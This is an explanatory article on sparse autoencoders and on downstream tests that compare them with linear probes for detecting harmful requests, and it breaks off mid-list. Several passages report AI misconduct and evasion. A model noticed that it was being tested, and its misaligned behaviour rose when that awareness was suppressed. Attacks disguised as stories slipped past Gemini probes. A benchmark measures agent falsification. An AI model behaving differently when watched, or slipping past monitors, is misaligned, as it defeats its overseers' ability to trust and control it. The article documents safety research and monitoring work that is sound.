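# Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines: the downstream-task tests and their results

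## What sparse autoencoders are and how their usefulness is tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs mainly on language models, because people can often name what a direction responds to, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. In 2023 and 2024, SAEs became one of the most popular methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by analyzing their inner workings. From late 2024, several groups tested whether SAEs perform practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests or changing what a model writes, better than older techniques that need less computation, and in most of those tests they did not.

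### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that list until the model can predict the next token from it. The numbers at any given point are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has one running list, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds its result to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, which makes it a good place to look for what the model has computed so far.

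Reading a layer's activations one number at a time rarely helps. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (a single unit of a layer) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active reveals very little about the text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped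 the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Many researchers think large language models work this way, but this is still a hypothesis. If they do, researchers have to look for the meaningful units among directions that span many neurons.

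### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation **x** of *n* numbers and computes *M* new ones, with *M* much larger than *n*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

This is the encoder. The function σ sets most of the *M* values to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each unit *i* of the dictionary is a latent, with an activation strength $f_i(x)$ and a fixed direction $d_i$. Many early papers call these units "features". Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latents", to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts that the language model is presumed to use. The open question is how closely the latents match those concepts.

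Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, so the SAE learns to use few latents. A larger λ means fewer active latents but a less accurate reconstruction. The average number of latents active on a token is called the L0. Training does not specify which concepts the latents should represent.

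A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be x = (3, 2, 1) and the dictionary hold four directions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0.6, −0.8)
- d₄ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

Suppose the decoder has no bias, and the encoder takes the dot product of x with each of these same directions and then subtracts 0.5. The dot products are 3, 2, 0.4 and −1. Subtracting 0.5 gives 2.5, 1.5, −0.1 and −1.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only the first two latents active. The reconstruction is 2.5d₁ + 1.5d₂ = (2.5, 1.5, 0). The error is (0.5, 0.5, 1), whose squared length is 1.5, about 11% of the squared length of x. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.4, for a total loss of 1.9.

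The first two coordinates come out too small because the subtraction that turned off d₃ also reduced the latents that stayed active. The third coordinate is zero because neither active latent points in that direction. If the model represents something important in that direction, anyone who reads only the latents will miss it.

SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function σ. A ReLU SAE, the original kind, sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty for the rest of its sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, keeps values above it unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. In the toy case, a JumpReLU with no subtraction and a threshold of 0.5 would keep the 3 and the 2 in full but still lose the third coordinate, which would reduce the error to (0, 0, 1).

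Real SAEs are far bigger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

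Outside researchers could not examine Claude, and training their own SAEs was expensive. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of JumpReLU SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a few layers of the 27-billion version. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the copies at different levels of sparsity, and their dictionaries range from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Most of the tests on downstream tasks used these SAEs. A 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

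### Where the descriptions come from

A trained latent is only a number and a direction, so researchers have to work out what it stands for. One way is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. Another, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls output-based, is to see which output words the latent's direction makes more likely.

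Because there can be millions of latents, researchers use a language model to interpret them, which is called automated interpretation. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, uses a common version. A language model is given passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. It is then given a new mix of passages, some that activate the latent and some random, and predicts from the description alone which ones activate it. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

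A latent can fit its description whenever it is active and still be inactive on some of the text the description covers. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Yet the latent missed several instances of the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active instead. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether a latent is active whenever it should be, than measuring whether its description fits when it is active. Low sensitivity matters more for detecting a concept than for browsing a model's concepts, because a detector that relies on the latent will miss cases.

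### The hopes of 2023 and 2024

Before the SAEs existed, Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They argued that listing *all* of a model's features would be a large step towards showing that certain kinds of mechanism are absent, and might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues added two more immediate uses, which were monitoring a network for a particular latent and changing the network's behaviour predictably by turning a latent up or down.

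Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. When they set the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to tell whether a model that looks safe in training will remain safe in use. But they thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding the rest with their current methods would take more computing than training the model had.

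Researchers can't directly check whether an SAE's list of concepts is nearly complete or has the right entries, because there is no list of the concepts the model really uses to compare it with. They therefore relied on the quantities in the loss, reconstruction error and sparsity. These are easy to measure and improve, but an SAE can do well on both and explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent by acting as a lookup table with one entry for every state the model can be in.

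A less extreme case occurred in practice when Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty. It improved their proxy measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify. Bricken and colleagues had searched for some time for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, and found nothing satisfactory. Automated interpretation does not solve the problem either, since a latent can have a clear description without being a unit of the model's own computation, and scores for individual latents do not measure how many concepts the dictionary lacks.

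The researcher Stephen Casper raised a more practical objection on 21 May 2024, the day Anthropic published its Claude results. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he checked the paper against ten predictions he had made two weeks earlier and judged that it fulfilled three. He called the experiments brilliant but thought they were largely hand-picked demonstrations. The research, he wrote, had "yet to demonstrate practical usefulness over baselines", meaning the simpler or standard methods that a new one must beat to be worth using. When a reader asked whether steering the model was not already a practical task, Casper replied that a proper test would fix the desired changes in advance, then compare SAEs with other techniques for making them. Another reader defended Anthropic by saying that outsiders could run such comparisons themselves but could not find out whether SAEs work on a model of that size.

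Anthropic's paper did contain one small comparison. For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues took the handful of examples they had used to pick out a latent and subtracted the activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases could not steer with them. But having so few examples put that method at a disadvantage. They also said they had not rigorously evaluated their latents against other ways of steering, so Casper's complaint still applied.

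### Detection

Researchers can test SAEs on downstream tasks instead of judging them by their own loss. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who moved away from SAE research after their own test in 2025, define a downstream task as one that "can be described without making any reference to interpretability". They reasoned that if SAEs will one day serve the ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that was not easy before. Failure on a single task proves little, because the task may suit SAEs badly. Most of the tests concern detection or steering.

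In detection, the job is to decide from a model's activations whether a text has some property, for example whether a user's request is harmful. The standard tool is a dense linear probe, which gives every dimension of the raw activation a weight:

$$p_{dense}(x) = s(w \cdot x + b), \qquad s(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function *s* turns any number into a probability. Training on labelled examples sets *w* and *b*. The SAE's entry is a k-sparse probe, which may look at only *k* latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, choose them by mean difference. With *P* the set of positive training examples and *N* the negative ones, they compute for each latent

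$$\Delta_i = \left| \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_i(x) \right|$$

and keep the set *I* of the *k* latents with the largest values. The probe is then

$$p_{SAE}(x) = s\Big(\sum_{i \in I} v_i f_i(x) + c\Big)$$

Suppose latent A averages 2.0 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones, latent B averages 3.0 and 2.8, and latent C averages 0.2 and 1.1. The averages differ by 1.9 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.9 for C. With *k* = 2, the probe uses A and C. It ignores B, the most active of the three, because B hardly distinguishes the two groups. Both kinds of probe are trained on the same labels, although the SAE itself was trained without any.

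As long as the chosen latents stay active, each $f_i(x)$ is a linear function of x, so a dense probe could in principle give the same answers as a sparse one. Apart from what the on-off thresholds add, the SAE's advantage would have to come from learning better from imperfect data. A dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit a spurious correlation, a pattern that happens to predict the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the concept. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. Testers therefore favoured small or noisy training sets, and out-of-distribution (OOD) test data, which differ in kind from the training data.

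The usual score is the AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two harmful requests scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless", but accuracy does. This probe classifies two of the four requests correctly with a cut-off of 0.5, and three with a cut-off of 0.3.

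### Steering

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs. The simplest edit adds a direction *d*, scaled by a chosen strength α, and lets the later layers carry on from the result:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

One cheap source for *d* is difference-in-means (DiffMean), the average activation of positive examples minus that of negative ones. An SAE offers its latents' directions instead. Users of SAEs often clamp a latent, which means holding its strength at a fixed value whatever the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow Anthropic's procedure. They compute the SAE's reconstruction and set aside the error, replace the latent's strength with α, decode, and add the error back so that the SAE's imperfections do not disturb the model. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, leaving

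$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

In the toy case, clamping the second latent from 1.5 to 10 adds 8.5 times d₂ and turns (3, 2, 1) into (3, 10.5, 1). Clamping a latent therefore adds its direction, with a strength that depends on the latent's current value. An SAE can beat DiffMean at steering only if its dictionary holds a better direction and the user can find it among thousands or millions. Both methods also compete with asking for the desired change in the prompt, which requires no access to activations.

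## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope published a test of its own SAEs. Smith and colleagues reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly. Probes that used SAE latents did worse, even on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to do better. The results appeared in a post of informal research notes that the team did not think would make a paper. The team also announced that it was moving away from basic research on SAEs, at least for a while.

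### The prediction

The team had put a great deal of work into SAEs without a clear way to tell whether it was succeeding. Smith and colleagues separated two hopes behind that work. The more ambitious one is that a model contains a definite set of true concepts and that SAEs will find them. By 2025 the team thought current SAEs were far from doing this, and was not sure that such a set exists. The more modest hope, the one that a downstream task can test, is that a rough understanding of how a model works will be enough for particular tasks, such as finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

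The team would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the standard method's score, provided that they reached it in a different way. The team wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people already cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

Sparse autoencoders were expected to have an advantage over simple baselines in avoiding spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn from its training examples into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples and doesn't help on others, but a probe will ignore it given enough data. A spurious correlation still works on new examples from the same sources but fails when the sources change, while true signal works in both cases. Testing on new examples from the same sources therefore only shows whether a probe has learned noise. Out-of-distribution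 (OOD) data is needed to distinguish true signal from spurious correlations.

The team predicted that a probe limited to a few latents would detect the true signal, and so perform better than a dense probe when the data changed. The prediction assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger or violence, and that the SAE has a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each.

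### The requests

The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, Google's chat-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The probes had to detect whether the user wanted something harmful, regardless of how the model responded. A harmful prompt that tricked the model into complying still counted as harmful, so a probe that only detected an upcoming refusal would have missed it.

For training, the team took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a set of requests for testing models' safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. It then added hard cases of both kinds. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, extra text meant to get a request past a model's safety training. Most jailbreaks set up a role-play, and one was a string of characters found by an automated search. For the hard harmless cases, the team kept the alarming text but placed it inside an instruction to do something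 trivial with the wording, so the model would not have to act on the request.

The team trained on four of the jailbreaks and two of the harmless wrappers, and held back two more of each for the OOD set. Where jailbreaks of one type varied in strength, it trained on the weaker ones. The OOD set also used different underlying prompts, taken from AdvBench (a second collection of harmful requests), a benchmark of innocent prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 OOD examples.

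HarmBench and Alpaca also differed in ways unrelated to harm, including their formatting, and a probe could have used those differences to tell the two datasets apart. The team removed the differences it found, some of which it had noticed by looking at SAE latents. One of those latents responded to question marks.

Each token in a prompt has its own activation, so the team also had to decide which activations to use. Taking each latent's maximum value across the prompt worked best in general. Using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole request there. Layer 20 gave the most reliable results. In a separate study of biology-related misuse, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear ones, because taking the maximum helped the SAE probes so much. It helped them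 only a little in DeepMind's test on harmful intent.

### What the probes scored

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. An AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe would score the harmless request above the harmful one in about one in a thousand pairs. The team had not expected such a simple method to do this well on what looked like a subtle task.

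Single latents were much worse. Even the best latent in the original Gemma Scope SAEs could not separate the training examples properly, so these SAEs had no single latent for harmful intent as the datasets define it.

Smith and colleagues tried k-sparse probes with *k* from 2 to 50 and found that adding latents helped. In their summary, they say that sparse probes fit the training data at a *k* of about 20. In their detailed results, they report that the gap to the dense probe largely closes from a *k* of 5 upwards, though a small gap generally remains. The sparse probes were nearly perfect on new examples of the familiar kind but weaker on the OOD set. The dense probe kept its accuracy on both, which the team called "the opposite of what we predicted". The team chose the latents by mean difference, and also by a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The two methods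 gave similar results, so poor selection is unlikely to fully explain the sparse probes' weaker performance.

Noise can't explain the result either, because both kinds of probe did so well on the validation set. The sparse probes must have relied more on patterns specific to the training sources. The team suggested several possible reasons, some involving flaws in these SAEs and others that would apply even to a perfect SAE.

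### Retraining the SAEs on conversations

The team first suspected that its SAEs were unsuited to the task. It had trained the chat model's Gemma Scope SAEs on that model's activations over ordinary pretraining text, formatted as user prompts without any model replies. If harmful intent matters mainly in chat, the SAEs might lack latents for it.

So the team made new SAEs from real chat data, training some from scratch and fine-tuning others, which meant training the existing SAEs further on the new data. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, and the team used fine-tuned SAEs for its remaining experiments because they were quicker to make. With these SAEs, the best single latent came close to the dense probe in some cases, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

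Variations on the training recipe made no clear difference. The team started from different versions of the SAEs and adjusted the schedule so that fine-tuned SAEs had no more total training than the others. It reset a share of the latents at random, in case the old ones were too fixed to learn new concepts. It also added the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training data, which might have helped if the earlier data had lacked the right kind of text. However, the team thought its measurements might be too noisy to show a real effect.

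### What the reconstruction leaves out

Sparsity was not the only handicap. The team also trained ordinary dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of the raw activation *x*. Such a probe can draw on every active latent at once, so a poor score can't be due to a limit on their number. For any weights *w*,

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The last term is the part of the score that comes from the SAE's error. A probe trained on the reconstruction can change its weights to make up for some of the loss, but it can't use information that is only in the error. For example, the SAE rebuilt the toy activation (3, 2, 1) as (2.5, 1.5, 0). A probe that reads the third coordinate gets 1 from the original and 0 from the reconstruction, and no choice of weights can recover the original value.

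The losses in AUROC, compared with a probe on the raw activations, were:

| SAE | Training examples | New examples of the same kind | OOD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On in-distribution data, the SAE lost almost no information relevant to the task. On the out-of-distribution set, the AUROC fell by 0.048, from about 0.999 to about 0.95, so the probe ranked roughly one in twenty pairs of harmful and harmless requests in the wrong order. An SAE can therefore appear faithful on the data researchers use to check it and still lose information that a detector will need later.

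Fine-tuning reduced the OOD loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. It helped the probes on latents more, which suggests that it mainly gathered the concept into fewer latents rather than recovering missing information.

### How far the result goes

The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. It had used SAE latents to find and remove spurious correlations from the data, then trained the dense probe on the cleaned data. Without that help, the dense probe might have learned those correlations and done worse on the OOD set. But the team thought it could probably have found the correlations without SAEs, since Kantamneni and colleagues had exposed similar faults using a dense probe.

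The baseline's score of 0.999 also left SAEs almost no room to do better on this task, though they could do worse. A harder version, on which dense probes made real mistakes, would have been a better test of the idea that sparse probes are more robust. The experiment covered only one concept in one model.

At about the same time, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, tried using SAE probes to detect deceptive behaviour. Smith and colleagues report that linear probes did better there too.

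A high AUROC doesn't make a probe a good monitor, though. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, used linear probes to look for falsification in records of agents at work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when the cut-off was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC can therefore be a misleading measure when harmful cases are rare and false alarms are a serious problem, as they are for any company that screens ordinary users' requests. The benchmark did not include SAEs, so these figures are not evidence in their favor.

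### The decision

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They intended to keep using SAEs as a tool, and said that they were not giving up on them and did not think everyone else should. But they suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs. In their view, the reason to invest so much had been that SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability, and they no longer expected that to happen soon, if ever.

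The Google DeepMind team found its result disheartening but would not have changed its research direction because of it alone. By then, other groups had reported similarly disappointing results in probing across 113 datasets, steering, and unlearning (making a model lose specific knowledge). SAEs had beaten proper baselines mostly in narrow or artificial settings. The team saw more promise in using SAEs to audit models and to suggest hypotheses about sets of text.

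The team said it might return to SAE research if it saw an important problem that SAEs looked able to solve, or real progress on their main faults. It wanted SAE researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time finding out what holds SAEs back on downstream tasks. Its own plans included studying what changes inside a model during further training, and examining models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive.

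Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave his own reasons in an exchange that Marks copied into the post's comments. He wrote that several attempts at downstream tasks had failed, including OOD probing and unlearning. SAEs also had many faults, such as missing some concepts, having latents with low sensitivity, and sometimes merging independent concepts into one latent. They also suffered from feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some cases because a more specific latent covers them. He thought the few successes were contrived or niche, or were discovery work. He argued that good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent result.

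Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a sparse probe on its latents might still generalise no better than a dense one. In his view, the team had tested whether a classifier does better when limited to a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classifiers. He would have accepted a test in which a person reads the latents' descriptions and chooses which ones the probe may use. Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that can't do it has a problem whatever the reason. He would have been happy with an SAE that came close, but he thought the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

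Marks's objection works well against the sparse probes, but it doesn't apply to the probes on the reconstruction. A perfect SAE would have lost no information in the reconstruction, and this one lost information that the task needed.

Another reader in the same thread thought the team had started from the wrong concept. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, for example by matching its labels only 98% of the time. A good SAE would find the model's concept, and a sparse probe using it would then disagree with some of the labels in the OOD set. In the reader's view, someone who wants to understand the model should prefer the model's concept. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The harmful-intent experiment can't show whether they can, because its labels came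 from people and weren't based on the model's behaviour.

### From SAEs to "pragmatic" interpretability

By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had broadened its change of plan into a new approach to research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gives up its earlier aim of fully reverse-engineering a model. It proposes instead to choose a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for a larger safety goal, and to try the simplest methods on it first. The team would develop complicated methods only if those failed.

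The team used its own work on SAEs as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 on them and thought it had learned little in the first months, because it had judged its progress by reconstruction and sparsity. It had learned much more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better, but this "by and large seems to have been false". It noted one counterexample. Nguyen and colleagues found SAEs better for building classifiers of personal information, although the SAE lost when the data were only in English.

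The team also drew on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual pre-release tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at noticing that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used difference-in-means to find a direction separating prompts that implied a test from prompts that implied a real user. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The Google DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model on such an abstract concept.

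In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda (2025) said that the usefulness of SAEs depends on what the researcher already knows. SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when nobody knows why a model is behaving as it does, but they had performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when someone already had a concept in mind and wanted to detect or change it. The harmful-intent experiment is an example of the second case, since the team had thousands of labelled examples before it started. This conclusion about SAEs is narrower and less pessimistic than the one many people took from the March post.

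The team's doubts had also spread beyond SAEs. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summed up Nanda's view as that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". The team was no longer trying to write out everything a model represents, so SAEs, however good, were less valuable to it than before.

### Gemma Scope 2

Later that December, the team released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of SAEs yet. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models and includes transcoders, related tools that approximate the computation in part of a model rather than its activations at one point. To make it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

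That is a great deal of computing for a method the team had moved away from, but it fits the team's earlier statements. Smith and colleagues had stepped back from research on how to build better SAEs but still used them for debugging and exploration. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on such tools is a lower priority and offers the release for other researchers to use. In the accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write that they are "less excited" about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour in models.

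The new SAEs apply several lessons from the March post. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues took SAEs trained on pretraining text and fine-tuned them on the Gemma models' replies to real users' prompts, much as the post recommended. They also used Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as one of the few recent signs of progress. This method trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which reduces feature absorption.

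Another change deals with latents that are active on a large share of all tokens and are often hard to interpret. If latent *i* is active on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, then the L0 is the sum of these fractions:

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

Two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens add 0.2 to the L0, as do one active on 19% and one active on 1%, so a penalty on the L0 alone is the same for both pairs. The March post added a term that grows with the square of the fraction of tokens on which each latent is active. The squares add up to 0.02 for the first pair and about 0.036 for the second, so the pair with the more frequently active latent now gets a larger penalty. With a version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues could remove every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens.

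That may not make an SAE more useful. Smith and colleagues had found that the penalty made reconstruction slightly worse at a given sparsity. It did seem to improve interpretability when frequent latents were given more weight in the average. They recommended this weighting because, in an ordinary average, thousands of rare, interpretable latents hide the few frequent ones that account for most of the activations. But they had not tried the new SAEs on steering or probing, and they warned that the penalty might simply split one hard-to-interpret latent into several. McDougall and colleagues still list finding tasks on which to compare SAEs with simple baselines as an open problem. To reverse its decision of March 2025, the team would have needed to see SAEs do better on such tasks.

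### Probes for Gemini

Smith and colleagues had suggested that companies could use linear probes to monitor their most capable models with little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did so. Four of the March post's eight authors took part. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and versions of them now run in Gemini products. They add very little computation because the model already computes the activations they use.

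The plain linear probe was not good enough for long prompts. In its simplest form, it scores every token and averages the scores, which works for short prompts. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and some of the test prompts hid a short harmful request among whole repositories of code. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt supplies only about 0.01% of the scores being averaged. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but raises the risk of false alarms, because a long, innocent prompt has many more chances to contain one high score.

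Kramár and colleagues therefore tried other ways to combine the scores. The probe they selected learns how much weight to give each token, computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, and takes the highest of these averages. The results below come from their main comparison, in which they set each probe's cut-off using a measure that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

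| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Known jailbreaks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, peak of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe (learned weights, whole prompt) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
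| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two, with only the probe's uncertain cases (about 8% of the total) passed to Gemini, gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Attackers could still get through by disguising their attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

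The simplest linear probe missed most of the known jailbreaks and nearly all the long attacks, whereas a linear probe in the March post scored 0.999 and handled jailbreaks it had not trained on. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the earlier score clearly didn't mean that the problem of detecting harmful requests was solved.

In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues compared sixteen classifiers in their main test. None of them used SAE latents, so the result is not another case of SAEs losing to a baseline. The researchers had difficulty combining evidence from a very long prompt, and a probe on SAE latents would have faced the same problem.

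## Sparse probing on 113 datasets

In February 2025, a month before Google DeepMind's post, Kantamneni and colleagues released a much broader test of the same idea, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained probes for 113 properties of text under several kinds of difficult conditions. SAE latents did not improve the results on average in any of these conditions.

The project first reached the opposite conclusion. In a two-week research sprint in late 2024, its lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, trained SAE probes on more than 60 datasets and reported the results in a post titled *SAE Probing: What Is It Good For? Absolutely Something!* Their SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods in 27% of cases across all datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of the cases with fewer than 34 training examples. When they deliberately mislabelled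 30% of the training data, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the methods practitioners already use.

But a method that wins a quarter of the time is useful only to someone who can tell in advance when it will win. Kantamneni and Engels tested whether they could, and also looked for stronger baselines. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were discouraged because, several times, a result looked promising for SAEs but the advantage disappeared once they found a good baseline.

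### The datasets and the probes

Each dataset consists of texts with yes-or-no labels, which the probe has to predict. One dataset labels whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, another whether the second half of a passage follows logically from the first, and a third whether a historical figure was a politician. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long.

The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of public SAEs. In most experiments, the probes used only the activation at the last token of the text. For Gemma, the team took that activation from layer 20, where the baselines did best on average.

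The team trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, and tried ten settings for each:

- Logistic regression, which is the dense linear probe described earlier.
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activation to the directions along which the training examples vary most.
- K-nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples.
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.
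- A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

The SAE probes used only logistic regression, on the *k* latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. In a preliminary run, probes did better with more latents and with SAEs that had a higher L0, while dictionary size hardly mattered. The team therefore took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three sizes (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents). It used *k* = 16 for probes that people could easily read and *k* = 128 for better performance. It based these choices on test scores, which it admits was a slight leak of test data. Any effect of the leak favoured the SAEs.

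### The quiver of arrows

To find out whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods, the team devised a test that it calls the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, it works like this:

1. Train all the baselines and score each one on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of training.
2. Choose the baseline with the highest validation AUROC, and record its AUROC on a separate test set.
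3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and choose again, still by validation score.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

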